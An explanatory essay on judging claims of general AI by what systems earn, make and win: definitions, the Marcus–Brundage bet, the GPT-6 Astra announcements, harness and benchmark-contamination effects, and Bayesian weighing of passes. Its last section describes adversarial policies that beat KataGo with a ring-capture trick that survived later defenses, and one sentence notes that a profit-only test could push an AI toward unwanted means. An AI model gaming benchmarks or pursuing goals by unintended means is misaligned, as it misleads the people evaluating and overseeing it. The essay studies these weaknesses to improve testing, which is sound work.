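# Testing for general AI by what it earns, makes and wins

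## What general AI means and why output is offered as proof

General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an AI system that can do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do, including tasks its makers never built it for. A narrow system does one kind of task well but cannot carry the skill to others. For example, a chess program that beats every grandmaster cannot prepare a tax return. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. Nobody since then has produced a test for general AI that everybody accepts.

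One way to test for general AI is to look at what a system produces. The argument is that if an AI can run a company at a profit, make money by investing, write a novel that the public buys or beat strong players at a game, it must have something like the intelligence that people use to do those things. A test that judges an AI by such results is an output test. But any one result comes from one kind of activity, and a general AI would have to be capable of most kinds.

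### Definitions by ability and by economic work

Morris and colleagues define general AI by ability. They start from a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, then grade systems on two scales, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least the median of those adults, "expert" the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" the 99th and "superhuman" better than everyone. Generality is how wide a range of non-physical tasks the system covers, and the range has to include learning new skills. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, rank as virtuosos but are classed as narrow. ChatGPT in its 2023 form is classed as general but ranks only as "emerging", about level with an unskilled person or somewhat better. A win over a world champion can therefore put a machine near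 the top for performance without raising its generality.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define general AI by the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of a century of statistical work on intelligence tests and divides human intelligence into broad abilities. They adapt psychologists' tests to measure ten of these abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, and weight them equally. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. An employer would notice the memory gap within a day or two, but the overall score does not predict employment. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure human-level AI and leave economic measurement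 to others.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, takes that wording to require that a system be capable across different kinds of work and do the work without a person directing every action. Morris and colleagues like that the definition offers a yardstick and doesn't depend on how a system works, but they have two complaints. The first is that some parts of intelligence have no clear price, although artistic creativity may show up indirectly in sales of books and films, and emotional intelligence in a chief executive's success. The second is that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, so a machine could be able to do a job and earn nothing from it because the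 law forbids it or customers dislike the idea. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the yardstick itself, telling Information Age that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

The charter's definition is also stricter than most definitions based on ability. Morris and colleagues match it to their "virtuoso" level of general AI, two steps above the "competent" level they think best fits most of the older definitions. But both kinds of definition contain the word "most", or something like it. Output tests usually cover a single trade, and a system that earns a fortune at one trade satisfies neither kind of definition.

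### The Turing test and why passing it settled little

The best-known test of machine intelligence requires no output except conversation. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In his game, a judge exchanges written messages and tries to tell whether a person or a machine is replying. Modern language models pass some versions, and Morris and colleagues conclude that the test cannot serve as a criterion for general AI. They argue that in practice it has often shown how easy people are to fool. In remarks reported by R&D World in *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of current AI, blames the "Eliza effect", the habit of treating a program as if it had human abilities.

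The difficulty of the Turing test also depends heavily on its rules, which Turing left loose. Ten minutes with randomly chosen members of the public is an easy test. A much harder version, from the forecasting site Metaculus, lasts at least two hours, and its judges and human contestants all know in detail how current AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human contestants. Some researchers still treat success on the Turing test as evidence of general AI, but even the hard version samples only what a system can do in conversation with a suspicious expert. The obvious way to find out whether the same system could keep a shop solvent or finish a novel is to let it try.

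### The output tests people have proposed

Many of the proposals concern work and money. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, proposed testing whether machines can hold the jobs that people do for pay. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, would give an AI $100,000 and ask it to make $1 million within several months. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once tied the term AGI to $100 billion in profits. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested a household test in which a robot walks into an unfamiliar home and makes coffee with whatever machine it finds there.

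People who argue about AI forecasts online have gathered many more such definitions, under half-joking names. "Book AGI" would write a book of over 200 pages, from a prompt of a paragraph or less, that reaches the New York Times bestseller list. "Truck AGI" would drive a truck from the East Coast of the United States to the West Coast. "Lawyer AGI" would win a formal court case against a human lawyer, provided the outcome was not obvious beforehand. Another definition in the same collection combines four unlike tests: a Turing test, a test of commonsense reading, the mathematics section of a college entrance exam, and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the system must explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. This combination is clumsier than a single test such as writing a bestseller, but it is at least meant to sample more than one ability.

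An obvious objection to the single feats, such as writing a bestseller or winning a contested lawsuit, is that hardly any human being could perform them. People who can't still have general intelligence. The same objection applies to another proposed threshold, the ability to do more than half of all the jobs people do, but its force depends on how jobs are counted. If they are counted by workers, one adaptable person with a few weeks of training for each job might be able to do half of them, because so many people work as cashiers, clerks or assemblers, but probably nobody could do half of all distinct occupations.

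The opposite objection is that a system might perform the feat and still not be general. Morris and colleagues raise it about five tasks that Marcus proposed in 2022, including understanding a film, understanding a novel and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. They write that failing some of the tasks may indicate that a system is not general, but it is unclear that passing all five would be enough to show that it is. They still see merit in complex tasks that people value in real life, which may resemble actual use more closely than many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) do.

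### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus later turned tasks of this kind into a wager. The other party is Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and is much more optimistic about AI progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms on 30 December 2024. If AI systems can perform eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can do fewer than eight, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The tasks come in three grades of difficulty:

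- Four are things one might expect of ordinary adults: follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters, do the same for a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times length and quality without inventing facts, and learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Two need the skill of a human expert: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
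- Four sit at the limit of what people can do: write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries; and turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check.

Under the bet between Marcus and Brundage, the books, screenplays and discoveries must come "with little or no human involvement". A panel of judges agreed on by both men decides everything and may take months to do so. Ten unrelated systems would not count. Some tailoring to each task is acceptable, on the reasoning that no person writes a great screenplay without having seen a film, but it must be modest. The post suggests about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The two men left out physical tasks such as cooking so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

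The creative items require work of Pulitzer or Oscar "caliber", which means the AI has to persuade the panel that its work is of that standard. It doesn't have to win either prize or sell a single copy. Because expert approval is separate from public success, an AI novel could top the bestseller list and pass as "Book AGI" but fail here, or find no readers outside the panel and still pass.

Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of generality, but not that a lower score would show its absence. The threshold is very high. A system that managed all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still need two of the four at the human limit. Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, therefore objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. It adds that Marcus had already helped to write a definition, the well-educated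 adult of Hendrycks and colleagues, before steering the argument to the ten tasks. The objection is fair if anyone uses the bet as a minimum standard for general AI, but it has less force against the bet as Marcus and Brundage wrote it.

In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a thread on Physics Forums, quotes the remark. Marcus is one of the two bettors, and the panel will decide the result. The bet has another year to run.

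### The claims of September 2026

Marcus was reacting to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said much the same on a podcast days earlier, but also suggested that AGI was "sort of" here or at least close.

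Brockman did offer reasons. In remarks carried by Formosa Deportiva in *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, he said that models were now solving mathematical problems that had stood open for 100 years, and that people could also use them to speed up the economy and in their own lives. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives some detail. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently cut that figure to 240, and Astra helped bring it down to 186. This is a real and impressive result, but in a single field. Nearly everything else in the post is a benchmark score, including 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

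ARC-AGI-3 is arguably the most relevant of these to generality. It puts a system in unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize, which makes the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. In the same report, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions) that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Its best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes.

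One argument that the higher score is fairer is that people keep their train of thought between moves. ARC Prize, however, believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warn that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. OpenAI replies in a footnote to the launch post that its harness changes two settings and that neither change specifically targets the benchmark. The dispute matters less because ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI on either score. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games have fixed rules and definite goals that the real world lacks.

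Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was less guarded. On 6 September he congratulated OpenAI on X, mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra, and wrote "AGI has arrived". He gave no definition and no further evidence (Expansión, *La AGI ha llegado*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Huang plainly does, since Nvidia sells the chips. It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

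The earlier announcement is more interesting because it came with an output test. Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, and R&D World describes his working definition as an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Huang then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that AGI had been achieved, because agents with general intelligence should find building a large company very difficult, but not impossible. A briefly popular app may owe much to luck and timing, and Huang's estimate suggests that he did not expect its success to carry over to building a company like Nvidia.

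Those who denied that AGI had arrived gave different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, confidently predicted to Information Age that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, but he did not name an example. Johnson argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough to support a verdict, which counts equally against a confident denial. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model a genuine advance by most reports but expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

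OpenAI's launch figures give Marcus some support. Astra completed 41.4% of AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out multi-step workflows, and scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks. Both scores were well above those of the company's previous model, but neither seems to show that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is the charter's standard.

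## How to write an output test and weigh a pass

Whoever sets an output test should write down its terms before the AI starts work. Otherwise, people will argue over them after the result, when they know which reading suits them. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a result can depend on a single term. Good terms make it clear whether a system passed, but deciding how much the pass should change anyone's opinion of the system's generality is a separate problem, mostly one of probability.

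### The terms to settle first

Suppose someone wants to test whether an AI can run an online tea shop at a profit. The tester has nine things to decide.

1. What the test covers: a model alone, or a model together with its harness. If the terms don't specify, the developer can bolt on an ordinary pricing program that does nearly all the work, and the model will get the credit.
2. The human share, meaning everything that people may do or decide. Somebody has to sign for the bank account. But if a helper also "just checks" the orders and cancels the worst four, the shop may make money without anyone knowing whose judgment earned it.
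3. The budget, for computing as well as for stock. A shop that clears $3,000 on tea has not made a profit if running the model cost $9,000.
4. The time, with a start date and an end date. A developer who is free to pick the end date will pick the week after Christmas, and nobody will hear about the losses in March.
5. The legal limits, and what a breach does to the result. Otherwise the AI can advertise the tea as a cure for arthritis and pass on the proceeds.
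6. The baseline. If the price of tea rises by a third during the test, an owner who bought stock and then did nothing would also have made money.
7. The measure and the pass mark. "Success" might mean sales, and an AI that sells $10 tins for $8 will have excellent sales.
8. The number of attempts. A developer who opens 50 shops and shows the public the best one has not run the same test as a developer who opened one.
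9. Who decides. The developer's own accountant could value the unsold tea at its full shop price and turn a loss into a profit.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games, not a business, but ARC Prize has had to settle most of these points in public. One is how much of a result comes from people. The foundation's design paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people made, with the machine contributing nothing. ARC Prize therefore keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard and recognizes only results from its own verification on hidden tasks, with a method that an academic panel has checked.

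Taking cost into account can reverse a comparison between an AI and people. The official score measures efficiency by counting moves, and at its highest effort setting Astra needed about half as many as the typical human tester. But Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for a set of 55 games, or about $350 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 a game. If the test had measured efficiency in dollars, the testers would have done better.

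The human baseline also depends on which people are counted, how they are scored and which tools they may use. ARC Prize takes the median player among those who finished a level, which leaves out everybody who got stuck. People can solve 100% of the games, in the sense that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Either figure would be accurate in a headline. Morris and colleagues ask whether the people in a baseline may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer should depend on how people do the task in practice. By that standard, a human shopkeeper used as a baseline in 2026 should probably be allowed a chatbot.

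To score a level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline number of moves by the AI's and squares the result. A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, where a plain ratio would give it 50%. Neither rule is wrong, but with a pass mark of 40%, the system would fail under the squared rule and pass under the plain ratio.

Legal limits can cause unfair failures as well as dishonest passes. If an AI fails because a bank won't open an account for a business with no human director, the failure isn't evidence about the AI's ability. Morris and colleagues also worry that Suleyman's million-dollar test could lead a system to pursue the money in ways nobody wanted, because profit is the only target.

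### The harness

The harness causes the most trouble in practice because it controls what the model sees at each step, including whether the model can still see its earlier reasoning.

In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, scored only 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3%. A general AI tested the same way might have failed only because it lacked the memory its makers normally supply.

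A harness can also raise a model's score by supplying skill that the model lacks. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on public games that the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with a hand-built harness. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Much of the skill behind the 97.1% presumably came from the people who built the harness.

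François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, distinguishes between these two cases in remarks reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out any harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a provider offers to every customer, as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported. This seems the right rule for output tests too. A tester who cares about generality could go further and require the same harness for the tea shop, the novel and the game, because if engineers have to rebuild it for each task, some of the generality comes from them and not from the AI.

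Researchers disagree about how much the harness usually affects scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. In one of their examples, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on a coding benchmark under a single harness, while changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.9% to 55.4%. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by contrast, the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded across 642 coding tasks and three models, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. However, one model used twice as much text per solved task under one harness as under another.

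Part of the disagreement may come from treating the harness effect as one number. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) finds that the effect depends on the pairing of model and harness, and a harness that helps one model can hurt another. It also cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so some apparent harness effects come from a poor connection to the benchmark. Strong models may need less help. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 34.3 with an elaborate harness and 33.7 with a very simple one. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which sets investment-banking tasks, found that the harness had a modest effect on the quality of the work and a large one on running time.

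None of this evidence comes from businesses that run for months, so my guess about them would be worth little. The pattern suggests that competent harnesses for short jobs are roughly interchangeable, but that a harness that deletes a model's memory or supplies its strategy can decide the result. Memory should matter more over several months than over an afternoon, and it already affects which model comes first on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* page puts GPT-6.2 ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, by 100% to 97.72%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% under the standard harness.

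Zhang and colleagues ask testers to publish the harness and either use the same one for every model or try every model with every harness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) adds that testers should state which decisions the harness makes. In its experiments, the differences between models disappeared from the scores when the harness handled every critical step. Likewise, if ordinary software handled a tea shop's stock, prices and refunds, the shop would do about equally well whichever model wrote the product descriptions.

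### What the result is supposed to measure

A test can have terms without loopholes and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how strongly a score is evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't measure traits like personality directly. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of their benchmark's construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

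Output tests do well on realism, which specialists call ecological validity, since a real shop has real customers. They do worse on content validity, which requires the tasks to cover all the important parts of the ability. Running a tea shop covers only a few of the things people can do. Profit also depends on factors unrelated to the AI, such as a cold winter or a rival closing. Bean and colleagues advise testers to check separately any incidental skill that could spoil the result. For example, if the shop fails because the AI could not fill in a supplier's web form, a separate test of form-filling would reveal the problem.

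Abilities tend to come together in people, so nobody worries much about whether a test of a human shopkeeper covers enough of them. A woman who runs a tea shop well can almost certainly follow a film and learn a new card game. The OECD's *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* warns against assuming the same of machines. Its account of what AI can do is badly out of date, but its reasoning still holds. One of its examples is Go, which is normally played on a 19-by-19 board. A beginner given a 20-by-20 board would probably play the whole game without noticing. The champion programs could not play on it properly, because they were designed for exactly 361 points.

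In another example, programs had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They scored fairly well while having very little of this ability. Researchers discovered that a program could often get the answer from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote the sentences had fallen into habits, such as adding a negation when they needed a contradiction.

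As in the Go example, a tester can change the shop's currency or cut off its main supplier halfway through the test and see whether the AI adapts.

### False positives and false negatives

An output test gives a false positive when a system that is not general passes it. Calling Deep Blue a general AI after its chess victories would have been this kind of mistake. The test gives a false negative when a general AI fails it, for example by going bankrupt because its bank froze the account.

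Most output tests reduce the risk of passing a system that isn't general by raising the risk of failing one that is, or the reverse. Writing a bestseller without help might be nearly sufficient to show general AI, but it is plainly not necessary. Following a new film is nearly necessary, since most adults can do it, but far from sufficient. To show that a system isn't general at a given level, Morris and colleagues would accept several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. To show that it is general, they would want it to pass the great majority of a broad set of tasks, including new ones that the testers add. They don't set a percentage, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100, because individual people can't do everything either.

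### How far a pass should move an opinion

"Close to sufficient" and "close to necessary" are vague, and probability makes them precise. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before the test, that the system is general. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a pass is if the system is general than if it is not. The posterior odds are the odds that a reasonable person should give, after the pass, that the system is general.

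Suppose the prior odds that a system is general are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Suppose 80% of general systems would pass the test, and 40% of systems that are not general. The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2, so a pass raises the odds to 2 to 4 and the probability to 33%. Counting systems gives the same answer. Out of 100 systems, 20 are general and 16 of those pass, while 80 are not general and 32 of those pass. General systems therefore account for 16 of the 48 passes, or a third.

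Suppose 80% of general systems pass a test, but so do 40% of systems that are not general. If the probability that a system is general starts at 20%, a pass would raise it to only about 33%, which is less than many people would expect. A failure is three times as likely from a system that is not general (60% against 20%), so it would cut the probability from 20% to about 8%.

The table compares this test with two others, starting from 20% each time. All the pass rates are invented.

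| Test | General systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |
| Write a bestseller | 2% | 0.1% | 83% | 20% |
| Follow a new film | 99% | 60% | 29% | under 1% |

A bestseller written by AI would be strong evidence of generality, but the lack of one is almost no evidence against it, so there is little point in reporting that AI has failed this test. The film test is nearly the reverse, because a failure would be stronger evidence than a pass.

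The pass rate among systems that are not general is hard to find, but a tester can get some idea of it by running simple programs and known narrow systems through the same test. ARC Prize does a crude version of this with software that presses buttons at random. It accepts a level only if random play solves it no more than once in 10,000 tries, although it allows a higher rate on the easy opening levels. For a tea-shop test, the tester could use a program that reorders whatever sold last week and prices it at 40% above cost.

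Several tests are better than one if they are independent, meaning that passing the first does not make passing the second more likely, either among general systems or among non-general ones. If a second independent test has the same pass rates as the first, passing it doubles the odds again, from 2:4 to 4:4, and raises the probability that the system is general from 33% to 50%. If exactly the same systems pass both tests, the second pass adds nothing and the probability stays at 33%. Real tests mostly fall in between. If 80% of the general systems that passed the first test would also pass the second, along with 60% of the non-general ones, two passes bring the probability to 40%.

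Running a tea shop and running a coffee shop are nearly the same test, because the same pricing trick, harness or helpful human could help a system pass both. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a related check. If scores on one mathematics benchmark correlate no more strongly with scores on another than with scores on history trivia, it is hard to claim that the first two measure mathematics in particular. This check needs some care when the target is generality, because a general ability would also make scores on unlike tests rise together. The tester should look for a shared shortcut, and the best protection is to choose tests that would need different shortcuts.

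### Counting the attempts

The arithmetic so far assumes one attempt. If each attempt has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every attempt fails. With a 2% chance of success per attempt and 50 attempts, it is about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. A developer that tries a poor system in 50 tea shops, with those odds, will probably have at least one profitable shop to show.

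This selection effect can greatly weaken a good test. Suppose that a general system would succeed in 10% of attempts and any other system in 2%. A success on a single attempt has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the probability that the system is general from 20% to 56%. If the developer instead makes 50 attempts and reports only that at least one succeeded, a general system has a 99.5% chance of producing that report and any other system has a 64% chance. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6, and the probability rises only to 28%.

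Failed attempts are easy to hide. A developer can restart the software after a bad week, or try several models and report only the one that passed. Rival companies may also run the same test and not disclose their failures, so the public sees only the successes even if everyone is honest. This problem is acute in investment records. One remedy is to register every attempt before it starts and publish all the results. Another is to require a system that passes to repeat the test, since one that had a 2% chance of passing the first time has only a 2% chance of passing again.

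Large contests select among attempts too. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams sent 98,208 entries to the two ARC Prize competitions of 2026. But a contest entry has to solve many puzzles, so a lucky guess on one hardly changes the total. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* mentions 120 tasks, with $50 of computing for all of them. A tea shop, however, produces only one profit or loss, so luck can decide the result.

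### When the test becomes a target

Goodhart's law is that a measure loses its value once people start aiming at it. Once a test for general AI is public, developers will train their systems to pass it, which raises the pass rate of systems that are not general. If that rate goes from 40% to 80% in the example above, the likelihood ratio drops to 1 and a pass is no longer evidence that a system is general.

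This can happen without anyone cheating. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles in the style of a known benchmark, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times if necessary. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose, with its two earlier benchmarks. The puzzles in those benchmarks represent colors as numbers. In one verification run, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colors in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the color code.

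The usual reply is that testers can keep new, unannounced versions in reserve. ARC Prize's principle is that the test taker must not know what the test will be, and Bean and colleagues recommend a held-out set of tasks for every benchmark. Hidden versions do reveal that some systems' public scores are inflated. In ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, one program that had won an earlier contest scored 39% on the public tasks but 17% on the hidden ones. Another entry scored 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the hidden ones, so a public test doesn't inflate every score.

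But hidden tasks in a familiar format may not be fresh enough, because a model that has practiced on millions of imitations has in effect practiced on the hidden tasks too. ARC Prize responded by making ARC-AGI-3 a set of interactive games. It published only 25 and held back 110, which it deliberately made unlike the public ones. Several recent models do well on the older puzzles but very poorly on the newer games. For example, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Training for the old format may explain part of this gap, though the games are also harder in other ways. The games were hard for the leading models for only a few months, with the best official score rising from 0.5% at the release in March 2026 to 100% by November. ARC Prize now plans a successor for early 2027.

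Morris and colleagues call for a "living benchmark", with an agreed way of adding new tasks. Testers of real output can do something similar. The AI has to know what business it is running, but the tester can announce only that it will be a small business, then pick a trade at random on the first morning. The trade might be selling tea, repairing bicycles or teaching Portuguese. Developers could still train for small businesses in general, which is closer to what the tester wanted to measure. The drawback is that every new draw means paying to set up another business and waiting several more months.

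## Winning games

Games are the easiest output test to judge because the rules settle who has won. Chess even has an exact scale of skill. The Elo system, which chess organizations use to rate players, predicts a player's expected score E from the rating gap d between that player and the opponent:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player with an Elo rating 200 points above an opponent's should take about 76% of the points, counting a draw as half. No comparable formula exists for running a tea shop. But an Elo rating measures skill at chess, which many people once thought was a sign of much broader ability.

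### What people expected chess to require

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. This was reasonable, because good human players plan, learn from their losses and sense which few moves are worth considering. Nobody can examine every line of play, so a machine would apparently need something like judgment too.

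In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. It examined roughly 200 million positions a second on specially built chips and scored them with a formula that engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. IBM's team could also adjust the program between games, so the human contribution was large.

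Computers took another 19 years to beat a top player at Go. A Go player has far more legal moves to choose from than a chess player, and nobody had found a simple formula for who is ahead, so Deep Blue's method didn't work. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one in March 2016. One of its neural networks was trained on games between strong human players and suggested promising moves. Another estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, and during a game it used both networks to guide its search through possible moves.

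AlphaGo's method was more general than the program itself. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used a single learning procedure to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting from only the rules. But it trained a separate network for each game, so the one that played Go could not play chess. All these programs were narrow, even though they passed tests that people had expected only a general intelligence to pass.

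### Did the critics move the goalposts?

AI researchers have long complained that critics change the test whenever a machine passes it. Critics treated chess as a mark of intelligence until 1997, then dismissed it as "just" calculation. In the best-known version of the complaint, the computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet, which is a standard no machine can meet.

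The reply is that the critics had made a mistake about chess and then corrected it. They had assumed that almost no system without general intelligence could beat the champion. If half of general systems could do it and only one in a thousand others could, a win would have a likelihood ratio of 500. Deep Blue showed that a company could deliberately build a winner with no general ability. The one-in-a-thousand figure was therefore far too low for machines designed to play chess, and a win by such a machine was little evidence of generality.

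I think this reply is right about Deep Blue, whose engineers could explain exactly how it won without general intelligence. But critics can too easily use it to dismiss any result. A critic who says, each time a machine passes a test, that the task never needed intelligence should eventually name a task that does. Marcus and Brundage did this in their bet by writing down the tasks beforehand.

### How a champion can still have gaps

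Even within a single game, a champion may not understand everything its opponents assume it does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opposing program, or adversary, against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones and moving to stronger ones as its win rate rose. The adversary could get the KataGo network's output for any position, but had no access to the network's internal workings.

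The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings strong enough to beat any human player. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of its games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large loop of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounding the loop from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until the adversary is one move from capturing the whole loop. The adversary is otherwise a terrible player, and Wang and colleagues report that it loses even to amateurs. The adversary therefore beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and an amateur beats the adversary. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle, because they place every player on a single scale.

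People can quickly learn to defend against this attack. It is simple enough that human experts have used it against KataGo without a computer's help, and they can easily explain the defense to a novice. Lee Sedol may also have a weakness that nobody has had the means to find, since no human champion has ever faced an opponent who had practiced against a frozen copy of the champion's brain.

KataGo was much harder to teach. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

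- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original adversary, but after some further training the adversary won 92% of the time with a slight variation on the same trick.
- The researchers ran nine rounds of an arms race in which KataGo learned to beat each new adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, beat the final version in 81% of games at a moderate search setting.
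- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. The ring attack worked on that too.

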